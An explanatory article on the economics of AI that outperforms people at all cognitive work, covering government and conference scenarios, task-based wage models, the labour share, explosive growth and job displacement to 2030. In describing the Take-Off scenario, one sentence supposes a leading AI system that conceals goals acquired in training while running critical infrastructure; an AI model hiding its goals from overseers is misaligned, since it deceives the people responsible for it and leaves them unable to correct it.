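# If AI outperforms humans at all cognitive work: economic disruption, the race to adopt, and the case for and against nationalisation

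## What the scenario supposes and the terms it needs

The full automation of cognitive labour is a hypothetical state of the economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do every kind of cognitive work better than people. Cognitive labour is work that produces thought, decisions, text, code, designs or communication, such as a tax return, a diagnosis or the plans for a bridge. It excludes physical work like laying bricks or lifting patients. Economists, forecasters and government planners use the scenario to ask what would happen to output, wages and jobs, who would receive the income, and whether states should own the companies that build the systems.

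### Threshold 2030

One compact statement of the premise comes from Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. The research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus hosted it, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) describes the three levels of AI capability in 2030 that the organisers presented to the 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters who took part.

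In Scenario 1, AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024 but still act only when directed. In Scenario 2, AI beats people at 95 per cent of well-scoped tasks but does worse at joining tasks, juggling several responsibilities and dealing with other people, so it still needs oversight. In Scenario 3, AI surpasses human performance at all cognitive work, and the systems work as "drop-in" replacements in nearly all jobs. A drop-in worker is an AI system that can take over a whole job without the employer redesigning it.

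Scenarios 2 and 3 differ by more than the missing 5 per cent suggests. Under Scenario 2, an employer whose system beats an accountant at nearly all well-scoped tasks still needs somebody to decide which task comes next, chase a client for a missing invoice and notice when two answers conflict. That person keeps a job, perhaps a better-paid one. The employer no longer needs anyone for this work under Scenario 3.

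Scenario 3 also leaves a gap between "all cognitive labour" and "nearly all jobs", because many jobs involve some lifting, driving, cutting or cleaning. AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive labour could do nearly all jobs only if capable robots arrive too, or if employers split the physical part of a job from the rest. It is safer to read the premise as covering cognitive work alone and to treat robots as a separate question.

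On the first day, the participants wrote about the economies and societies that each scenario might produce. On the second, they split into five groups and drew causal diagrams, one each for productivity, the spread of AI, income inequality, the output of developing countries and quality of life. They then used the diagrams to make numerical predictions, assuming that Scenario 3 held. This was two days of structured brainstorming by 30 people, so it is a useful source of mechanisms to examine, but its numerical predictions are weak evidence.

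### The British government's version

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), produced with the AI Security Institute and the science and technology department, covers similar ground in far more detail. It describes three trajectories for AI progress to 2030. In Trajectory 1, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Trajectory 2, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in Trajectory 3, it outperforms human experts at virtually all of them. Comparison with experts is a stricter standard than the one in Threshold 2030, though "virtually all" is slightly less strict than "all dimensions".

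The office wrote five scenarios within the trajectories and scored each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and access is cheap. High security means systems act as intended and stay under human control. High displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Global cooperation |
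|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The number of jobs lost depends on more than how capable AI is. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but displacement is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate any role that a person could do remotely.

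Trajectory 3 has a single scenario, Take-Off, which adds many assumptions to the premise. Adoption is fast because an arms race and commercial pressure drive it, and physical and regulatory obstacles are mostly overcome. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy booms, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. The leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems, China has fully nationalised its AI sector, and the public uses models about six months behind the frontier. The leading system acquired goals during training that it conceals while running critical infrastructure.

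None of this follows from capability alone. Take-Off doesn't describe AI that outperforms experts and is also safe, widely owned or slow to spread, although its premise allows those combinations. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable systems will have more users, but it accepts that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is tight or if legal and cultural barriers persist. It also leaves out any policy response by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario.

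### What a scenario is for

A scenario describes what would follow if a premise were true, without assigning the premise a probability. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as out of scope. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the method mathematically. Its model takes a future path of AI capabilities as input and calculates the resulting paths of output, wages and unemployment. Anyone who doubts the input can change it and run the model again.

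Britain's Department of Health and Social Care did the same when it adapted the government scenarios. It assumed high AI capability rather than leaving it as an uncertainty, because the department needed to know how the health system would deploy and govern such AI and who would gain from it.

A forecast has to take into account how likely a scenario is, so it can differ widely from what people describe when they assume the scenario is true. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average probability of 14 per cent that a rapid-progress scenario would be the closest match to the real world in 2030. At Threshold 2030, the organisers asked participants to set aside their own expectations for the scenario exercises and to use them for the forecasts. The same people who wrote of mass unemployment under Scenario 3 forecast fairly ordinary numbers for 2030. These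 results don't contradict each other, but a figure from a scenario exercise should not be read as a prediction until someone multiplies it by the chance that the premise comes true.

### What the premise leaves open

A machine does a task better than a person if its work is of higher quality, but at least five other factors also affect the economic result.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, robots largely lag behind people unless engineers have built them for the specific role.

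Adoption also depends on the cost per task. If a market report costs £60 from an AI system and £40 from an analyst who writes it almost as well, many firms will keep the analyst. The Threshold 2030 group that studied the spread of AI traced cost to the price of energy, the efficiency of algorithms and the ratio of human to AI costs. Take-Off assumes that AI is much cheaper than a human worker.

The number of AI workers that can run at once is roughly the available computing power, or compute, divided by the amount each one uses. Because compute is limited, a system that could do any job might do only a small fraction of all jobs for some years, and its owners would use it first for the work that pays best. The Government Office for Science warns that compute, data and energy may be a significant constraint in many futures.

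AI may also need legal permission to do some work, since a law can reserve a decision or a signature for a licensed human however well the machine performs. Participants at Threshold 2030 expected new labour protection laws to slow automation and looser rules on clinical trials to speed it up.

Finally, Threshold 2030's description of Scenario 3 specifies what the systems can do, but not whether they will do what their users intend, a property researchers call alignment. Alignment matters for economics as well as safety, because an employer who cannot trust a very capable system must pay for supervision, which reduces the savings from using it.

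### How near AI stands in December 2026

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's 50 per cent time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 50 per cent success rate is also far below what employers expect of workers.

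By this measure progress is very fast. The horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update put it at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* locates the recent acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train a model on its own successes and failures. Models do worse where answers are harder to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.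 *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its conclusion on a test that gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars of computing credit. Inside OpenAI, agents now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still choose the priorities and judge the results, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Everyday work also looks harder than the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. All this puts AI well past Threshold 2030's Scenario 1 and, in work with checkable answers, close to Scenario 2. It is not yet a drop-in worker, largely because it lacks the judgement that separates Scenario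 3 from Scenario 2.

### Four economic terms

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive, with the rest going to the owners of capital. If a country earns £100 billion and pays £60 billion of it to workers, its labour share is 60 per cent. If AI then raises income to £150 billion while total pay stays the same, the labour share falls to 40 per cent.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. For machine work *M* and human work *H*, with prices *p*<sub>M</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub>, it is

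σ = (percentage change in *M*/*H*) ÷ (percentage change in *p*<sub>H</sub>/*p*<sub>M</sub>), for small changes and a fixed level of output.

With σ at 0.5, for example, a 10 per cent rise in the price of human work relative to machine work raises the ratio of machine to human work by only about 5 per cent. When σ is below 1, buyers can't easily replace one input with the other, so the scarcer one limits total output. When σ is above 1, buyers switch readily, and a growing share of spending goes to whichever input becomes cheaper. Much of the disagreement over wages under full cognitive automation is about the value of σ.

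Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy. For example, a small-town solicitor might start using a drafting system that big city firms bought three years earlier.

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private firm or industry to state ownership, either in full or through a controlling stake. China's takeover of its AI sector in Take-Off is an example, but a minority shareholding or a strict licence would not be.

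### From capability to state ownership

These terms describe steps in a causal chain. AI that outperforms people at cognitive work changes how much an economy can produce and what employers will pay a person to do the same work, and both effects depend on the elasticity of substitution. If employers pay less or hire fewer people, jobs disappear at a pace that depends on diffusion. Firms that adopt AI early may undercut their rivals, who must then adopt it quickly too, and countries may face the same pressure. A falling labour share reduces revenue from taxes on wages just as more people need support. Meanwhile, profits concentrate in a few companies with unusual power over everyone else's work, and voters and politicians begin to ask whether the state should own them. Any of these steps might not happen. For instance, if compute stayed scarce enough to keep AI more expensive than human labour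 in most occupations, wages and tax revenue might hardly change, and the argument for nationalisation would have to rest on security or on the companies' power instead.

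## How output and wages respond when machines do all cognitive work

Economists mostly study automation with task models, in which output depends on many different tasks, each done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Running a hospital, for example, involves reading scans, scheduling operations, lifting patients and cleaning wards. As machines improve, they take over tasks from workers. The effect on output and wages depends largely on whether any essential tasks stay with people.

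### How a task passes from a worker to a machine

A firm compares what each task costs to complete and uses the machine when

*r*/*ψ*<sub>K</sub> ≤ *w*/*ψ*<sub>L</sub>,

where *r* is the cost of an hour of machine time, *w* is the hourly wage, and *ψ*<sub>K</sub> and *ψ*<sub>L</sub> are the amounts of the task that the machine and the worker complete in an hour.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this rule to every task and then combine the tasks into total output:

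*Y* = (Σ *α*<sub>i</sub> *Y*<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

Here *Y*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task *i* completed, *α*<sub>i</sub> is its weight and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. Total output then stays finite even if some tasks are in unlimited supply, because the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit it.

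If machines improve gradually, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines go on improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and capital cannot explain, would not have happened. These figures are fragile because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT's answers implied, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1 points.

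Automation can both lower and raise wages. It displaces workers from the tasks that machines take over, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for workers in the remaining tasks. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that the net effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, and that wages fall only when this elasticity is well above standard estimates. But those estimates come from earlier technologies and may be far too low for a drop-in worker, which is by definition a very close substitute for a person.

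### A worked example

Suppose that an economy needs only cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*, and that

*Y* = 1/(0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*).

The elasticity of substitution is 0.5. People supply one unit of each kind of work throughout, and machines supply anything beyond that. In a competitive market, a unit of work earns whatever one more unit would add to total output.

| Cognitive output | Physical output | Total output | Pay per unit of cognitive work | Pay per unit of physical work | Physical work's share of income | People's share of income |
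|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 2.19 | 81% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% | 1% |

When machines raise cognitive output tenfold, total output rises to only 2.7 times its original level. Even unlimited cognitive output would raise it to only 3.3 times. An architect's office that can design ten times as many houses still needs someone to build them. With the tenfold increase, pay for a unit of cognitive work falls by 93 per cent, while pay for a unit of physical work rises more than sevenfold.

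Displaced workers would look for other work. Suppose 70 of every 100 workers start in cognitive jobs and 30 in physical ones, all on the same pay. If the 70 could retrain and do physical work as well as the 30, physical output would rise to 3.3 and total output to 6.25. Everyone would then earn 3.5 times the original wage. This case is optimistic, since few accountants could quickly become good roofers, but it shows that machines can take over all cognitive work and still leave workers as a whole much better off. It also assumes that there are buyers for everything produced, which might not be true after a large loss of wages.

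The result reverses when machines can do the physical tasks too. Total output is 10 with 10 units of each kind of work and 100 with 100 units of each, because no scarce input limits it. Pay for physical work drops from 2.19 back to 0.30, since an employer will not pay a person more than a machine costs. Pay for cognitive work recovers to 0.70, because an extra design is worth more when machines can build the house. If physical work is harder to automate than cognitive work, *C* will stay larger than *P* and cognitive pay will recover less. Either way, people's share of income shrinks towards zero as machine output grows.

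### How much depends on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the gain from making some tasks unlimited while the rest stay fixed. If those tasks earn a share *s* of income at the start, total output grows by a factor of

(1/(1−*s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>.

With *s* at 0.7 and σ at 0.5, this gives the factor of 3.3 in the table. With σ at 0.3 the factor is only 1.7, and with σ at 0.75 it is 37. Jones and Tonetti put the share of cognitive labour much lower, at a third of American GDP, and prefer a σ of 0.3. On those numbers, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 18 per cent. With σ at 0.5 GDP would rise by 50 per cent, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple.

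The 18 per cent should not be treated as a forecast, because it leaves out retraining and any help that AI gives to research, and it rests on an elasticity that is hard to measure. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.92 between capital and labour in the United States and 0.72 in a pool of eleven other rich countries. These estimates describe how whole economies substitute capital for labour, including by automating new tasks, so they are not directly comparable with 0.3. They do not measure how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of physical work, which is what matters most when AI does all the thinking.

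### When computers can replace every kind of work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens in the long run when computers can do everything. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do all economically valuable work with compute. This includes physical work, because he assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job needs. It also includes work such as therapy, where he argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their formal response to the chapter, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms, which allows rigorous argument about its effects.

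The amount completed of any type of work is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute assigned to the work and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every type of work and that total compute grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is work that growth requires, whether or not a machine can do it. Output cannot keep rising unless the amount of this work also rises or its price grows without limit. Likely examples are food production, energy, logistics and national defence. Supplementary work is work the economy doesn't need more of to keep growing, such as crafts, hospitality or, he suggests, academic economics.

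Restrepo proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because the supply of human work is fixed and compute keeps growing. If only people grew food, the economy would have ever more of everything else and no more food, so it would eventually be worth using some compute for farming. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. This principle doesn't reserve any essential job for people when compute keeps growing, though it may seem to.

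Once that has happened, and if all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H* is the compute that it would take to replace the whole workforce, and *A* is the value of a unit of compute. Before AGI, people and computers multiply each other's output. Afterwards they simply add to it, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

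A worker's wage then settles at the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work takes £30 of compute, the plumber earns £30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. People who do supplementary work that machines haven't taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise someone would automate the job. Wages stay positive because compute is scarce, but they stop rising with output.

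The labour share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the compute needed to replace the workforce and *Q* is the compute the economy has. It tends to zero as *Q* grows. If *H* and *Q* are both 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If *Q* rises to 9,900, they receive 1 per cent. The timing is much less clear. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and the human brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, so all the world's computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. That comparison suggests a tiny labour share is a long way off, though AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job.

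Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they would earn more there than in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. The table is consistent with this result: people's total pay is 1 at the start, about 2.2 when machines supply most of the cognitive work, and 1 again when machines do everything. The result applies only to total wages, and in the second row cognitive workers lose nearly all their pay while the total more than doubles.

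### Physical work that machines cannot do

The conclusion that the labour share falls to zero depends on assuming that enough compute can replace any worker. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops this assumption by letting the compute needed to replace people be infinite for some essential physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room or picking up a cup, are often very hard for computers, while some things people find hard, such as algebra, are easy for them.

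He combines cognitive work *C* and physical work *P* in a Cobb–Douglas formula,

*Y* = *A* *C*<sup>1−β</sup> *P*<sup>β</sup>,

which has an elasticity of exactly 1. Under this formula, each kind of work receives a fixed share of income whatever its quantity. If machines do all the cognitive work and people do all the physical work, the labour share settles at β. With β at 0.5, workers keep half of an income that goes on growing, at half the growth rate of compute, and wages rise with it.

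The labour share stays at β only because the elasticity is 1. In the worked example, where it is 0.5, physical work's share rises towards 100 per cent and output stops growing. With an elasticity above 1, its share would fall towards zero. Bara also treats physical work as a single block that people do entirely by hand. If robots could do most of it and people kept only a few tasks, such as repairing old pipes in awkward spaces, workers would receive only those tasks' share under the same formula.

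His numerical example assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work and that compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines become able to do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92, and the labour share falls from 100 per cent to 50 and then to zero. A very large but finite compute requirement therefore protects workers for a few generations, but not for ever unless compute stops growing. Bara presents his model as allowing some tasks to take more compute to automate than others, but Restrepo's model already allows this. The models differ on whether some essential task is impossible to automate with any amount of compute. Most people deciding on a career would care less about that question than about the 80 years between the automation of cognitive work and that of physical work.

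### Wages on the way to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh study the years before full automation. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in capital. Automation leaves workers competing for fewer tasks, while investment makes the remaining workers more productive.

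The outcome depends on how many very complex tasks exist. If there are always enough harder tasks, people never run out of work and wages may rise for ever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a scenario for each case. In its business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate. In its baseline AGI scenario, complexity has an upper limit, which machines reach within 20 years. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

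Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising. A country's wages could rise for ten years while machines came closer to automating the last human tasks. If AI outperforms people at all cognitive work, it does even the most complex cognitive tasks better than they do, so any endless supply of harder tasks for people would have to be physical.

Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall below their old level assumes that people start with no computers and that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, so workers can always go back to producing what they did before. Wages could still collapse in practice because real workers also need machines, buildings, land and energy. If investors move capital to data centres and robots, or AI companies outbid everyone else for electricity, the remaining workers become less productive. Korinek and Suh find that scarce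 resources that nobody can reproduce may deepen the fall in wages. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when other resources are limited, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Trammell and Korinek's review of this literature concludes that full automation would greatly raise growth and lower the labour share, but that wages could rise or fall, partly because of natural resources.

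The speed of the change also matters, and Restrepo describes two extremes. If compute is the limit, firms automate a task only when they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile. Workers move gradually to other tasks and total wages rise throughout, although pay in some occupations falls for a time. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and employment in it drops at once. People whose skills machines still lack can earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated. A court interpreter's pay, for example, might rise each year until a system can do the whole job, and then drop.

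### Who gains when average wages rise

Average pay can rise while the labour share falls, because the average hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent while output per hour rises from £50 to £70, the hourly wage rises from £30 to £35.

Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share (the share of income that goes to workers) that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation can lower it and still raise wages. They estimate that it is above that level in all twelve countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share (from 60 to 59.4 per cent, say) would raise the average wage by about 2.4 per cent. The falling share accounts for about 16 per cent of US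 real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

Autor and Kausik's result is useful evidence against treating every fall in the labour share as a loss for workers, but we can learn little from it about full automation. The American share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, which is small compared with a fall towards zero. The size of the estimate is also doubtful because it depends on the unit used for capital. The formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which is several times larger when capital is in dollars than when it is in thousands of dollars, and may even be negative in thousands. Autor and Kausik also warn that the result depends on competition. If the labour share falls because a few firms gain the power to raise prices or hold down pay, wages should fall with it.

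An average can also hide very different results for different workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide them into three groups by their role in production:

- Substitutable workers, such as translators and customer service staff, do tasks that AI can do. Their pay follows the price of AI, so it falls as AI becomes more productive.
- Final-goods workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it. Their pay rises in line with GDP.
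- Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are essential for building AI and are also useful elsewhere. Their pay rises faster than GDP, because other employers must compete with AI companies for them.

In this model, the pay gap between engineers and translators depends only on how productive AI is. Training more engineers would not narrow it, because AI companies would hire the extra engineers and produce more AI. A monopoly over AI would narrow the gap, because a monopolist charges more, sells less and so displaces fewer people. It would also reduce total output.

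These results depend on the assumption that AI cannot replace the people needed to build it, which is a fair description of 2026. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 have a similar split, with cognitive wages growing more slowly than they would without AI and other wages growing faster. But designing an AI system is cognitive work. Once AI outperforms people at all cognitive work, the engineers would compete with AI just as the translators do, and their high pay would last only through the transition. Teachers would also compete with AI, except in the parts of the job that need a person in the room.

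### Whether growth would explode

Economists disagree most about growth. In most growth models, new ideas raise productivity but become harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. If AI can do research, better AI adds to the supply of researchers, which then produces still better AI.

Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI also doubles the amount of research it can do, and that each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third under seven, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Economists call this explosive growth, and they call the moment when the numbers reach infinity a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the acceleration. If each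 doubling instead needed three times as much research as the last, it would take 1.5 times as long and progress would slow.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many fields of research that help one another. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. The model also includes a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

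Jones and Tonetti include a similar loop and find much slower growth. When they assume that automation continues at its pace in American private business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant, and growth reaches just 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and comes close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

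In their model, the long run depends on those last tasks. If people must always do 5 per cent of the work, unlimited productivity in the other 95 per cent multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Almost all income then goes to workers. If machines can do everything, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. But in the simulation based on past private business, these two futures look almost identical for the next 75 years, so people could not tell from decades of ordinary growth which one was coming.

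Weak links slow growth in two ways in this model. They limit the gain from each newly automated task, and they also weaken the loop between output and research. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number, Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (*g*<sub>L</sub> + *x*/(1−σ)) / *g*<sub>Y</sub>,

where *g*<sub>L</sub> is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, *x* is the rate at which tasks pass to machines and *g*<sub>Y</sub> is economic growth. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Their detailed calculation gives 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. The private business figure is too close to 1 to settle anything. By the approximate formula, raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 1.75 per cent a year would take Φ to 1, and the 1.7 comes from the answers that ChatGPT gave. Crossing the line by so little would hardly change this century, though, because a loop that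 is only just strong enough takes a very long time to build up speed.

The dispute is largely about whether research can be automated well before the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use a single process of automation for goods and ideas, so research speeds up only as fast as the whole economy is automated. Davidson and colleagues let each field automate at its own rate and start with software research fully automated. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation moves through the remaining tasks fast enough.

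Restrepo reaches a third result, in which AI does all scientific work and growth is fast but does not explode. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year, output might grow by 30 per cent, with the extra 10 points coming from new ideas. Growth does not explode because he fixes the growth of compute in advance, so a richer economy cannot build data centres any faster. Davidson and colleagues instead let higher output fund more research. That feedback seems realistic, given how much technology companies already spend on computing, but chip factories and power stations take years to build, and a six-year explosion would leave little time to build them.

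Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links, because a computer can do a calculation instantly but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Benjamin Jones (2025) expresses the same point in terms researchers can measure. AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. As long as they do, Davidson and colleagues' simulation does not apply, however quickly AI agents do everything else.

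## How many jobs go, and how fast

Task models show where wages settle once workers have changed jobs, but they leave out the transition, when a laid-off analyst may spend months looking for work. Korinek and colleagues include this transition in a model of the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the model in September 2026.

### How much work moves

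The model divides American workers into two groups. The cognitive group, 62.4 per cent of workers, does management, professional, sales and office work. The other group does everything else, such as building, driving and cooking. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group. The division is rough, since nurses count as cognitive workers although much of their job is physical.

Each scenario sets values for seven inputs. The last two describe how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

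| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Value of job-hunting outside one's own group, relative to inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |
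| Share of their staff shortage that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 per cent in 2030, depending on the scenario. All three start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 per cent of work and people used it on 10 per cent of that, or 1.4 per cent of all work. The 14 per cent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's own AI, Claude. The 10 per cent is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys of firms.

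Cheaper cognitive work raises total output, and a bigger economy needs more building, driving and cooking. If workers could switch jobs instantly, employment in the other occupations would grow by roughly

*b* × [*p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − σ)(1 − *p*)*a*],

where *b* is the share of all work done with AI, *p* is the part of it that AI does alone, *n* is the number of new human tasks per automated task, *a* is the logarithm of the productivity gain and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, set at 0.5. The first term in the brackets counts the tasks that workers lose to AI, minus the new ones they gain. The second counts the labour that AI saves by making the remaining workers faster, minus the labour needed for the extra work that customers buy at lower prices.

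In the substantial scenario, employment in the other occupations rises by 0.12 × (0.5625 + 0.0563), or 7.4 per cent. Cognitive employment falls by the same number of people, but that is only 4.5 per cent of cognitive jobs because the group is larger. In the extreme scenario, the exact version of the formula gives a rise of 39 per cent in the other occupations and a fall of 23 per cent in cognitive ones.

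### How displacement becomes unemployment

In practice, workers take time to switch jobs and wages take time to adjust. If analysts' pay fell at once to the level at which employers would keep them all, none would have to lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay for cognitive work closes only half the gap to that level in a year. In the meantime, employers want fewer cognitive workers than they have. They first leave posts empty when people quit, and lay people off only if that isn't enough. In the model, about 0.63 per cent of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal month, so an employer can shrink its cognitive workforce by about 7 per cent a year without layoffs.

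People who lose cognitive jobs must then compete for work in occupations they don't know. In American data for 2010 to 2019, 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive group, while 11 per cent of other unemployed workers who found a job found it inside that group. From this, Korinek and colleagues calculate that looking for work outside one's own group is 17 per cent as effective as looking within it. Professionals and managers find the move harder than sales and office staff do. Of those who find work, 10 per cent of professionals and managers leave the cognitive group, compared with 28 per cent of sales and office staff. The 4 per cent in the extreme scenario is an assumption, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure how they fare.

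The result depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive pay adjusts immediately, it ends up 42 per cent below its level without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay takes seven years to adjust halfway, it is 2.8 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment reaches 24 per cent. Someone looking only at the unemployment rate could therefore miss most of the harm in a country where employers cut pay easily.

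### The three scenarios in 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
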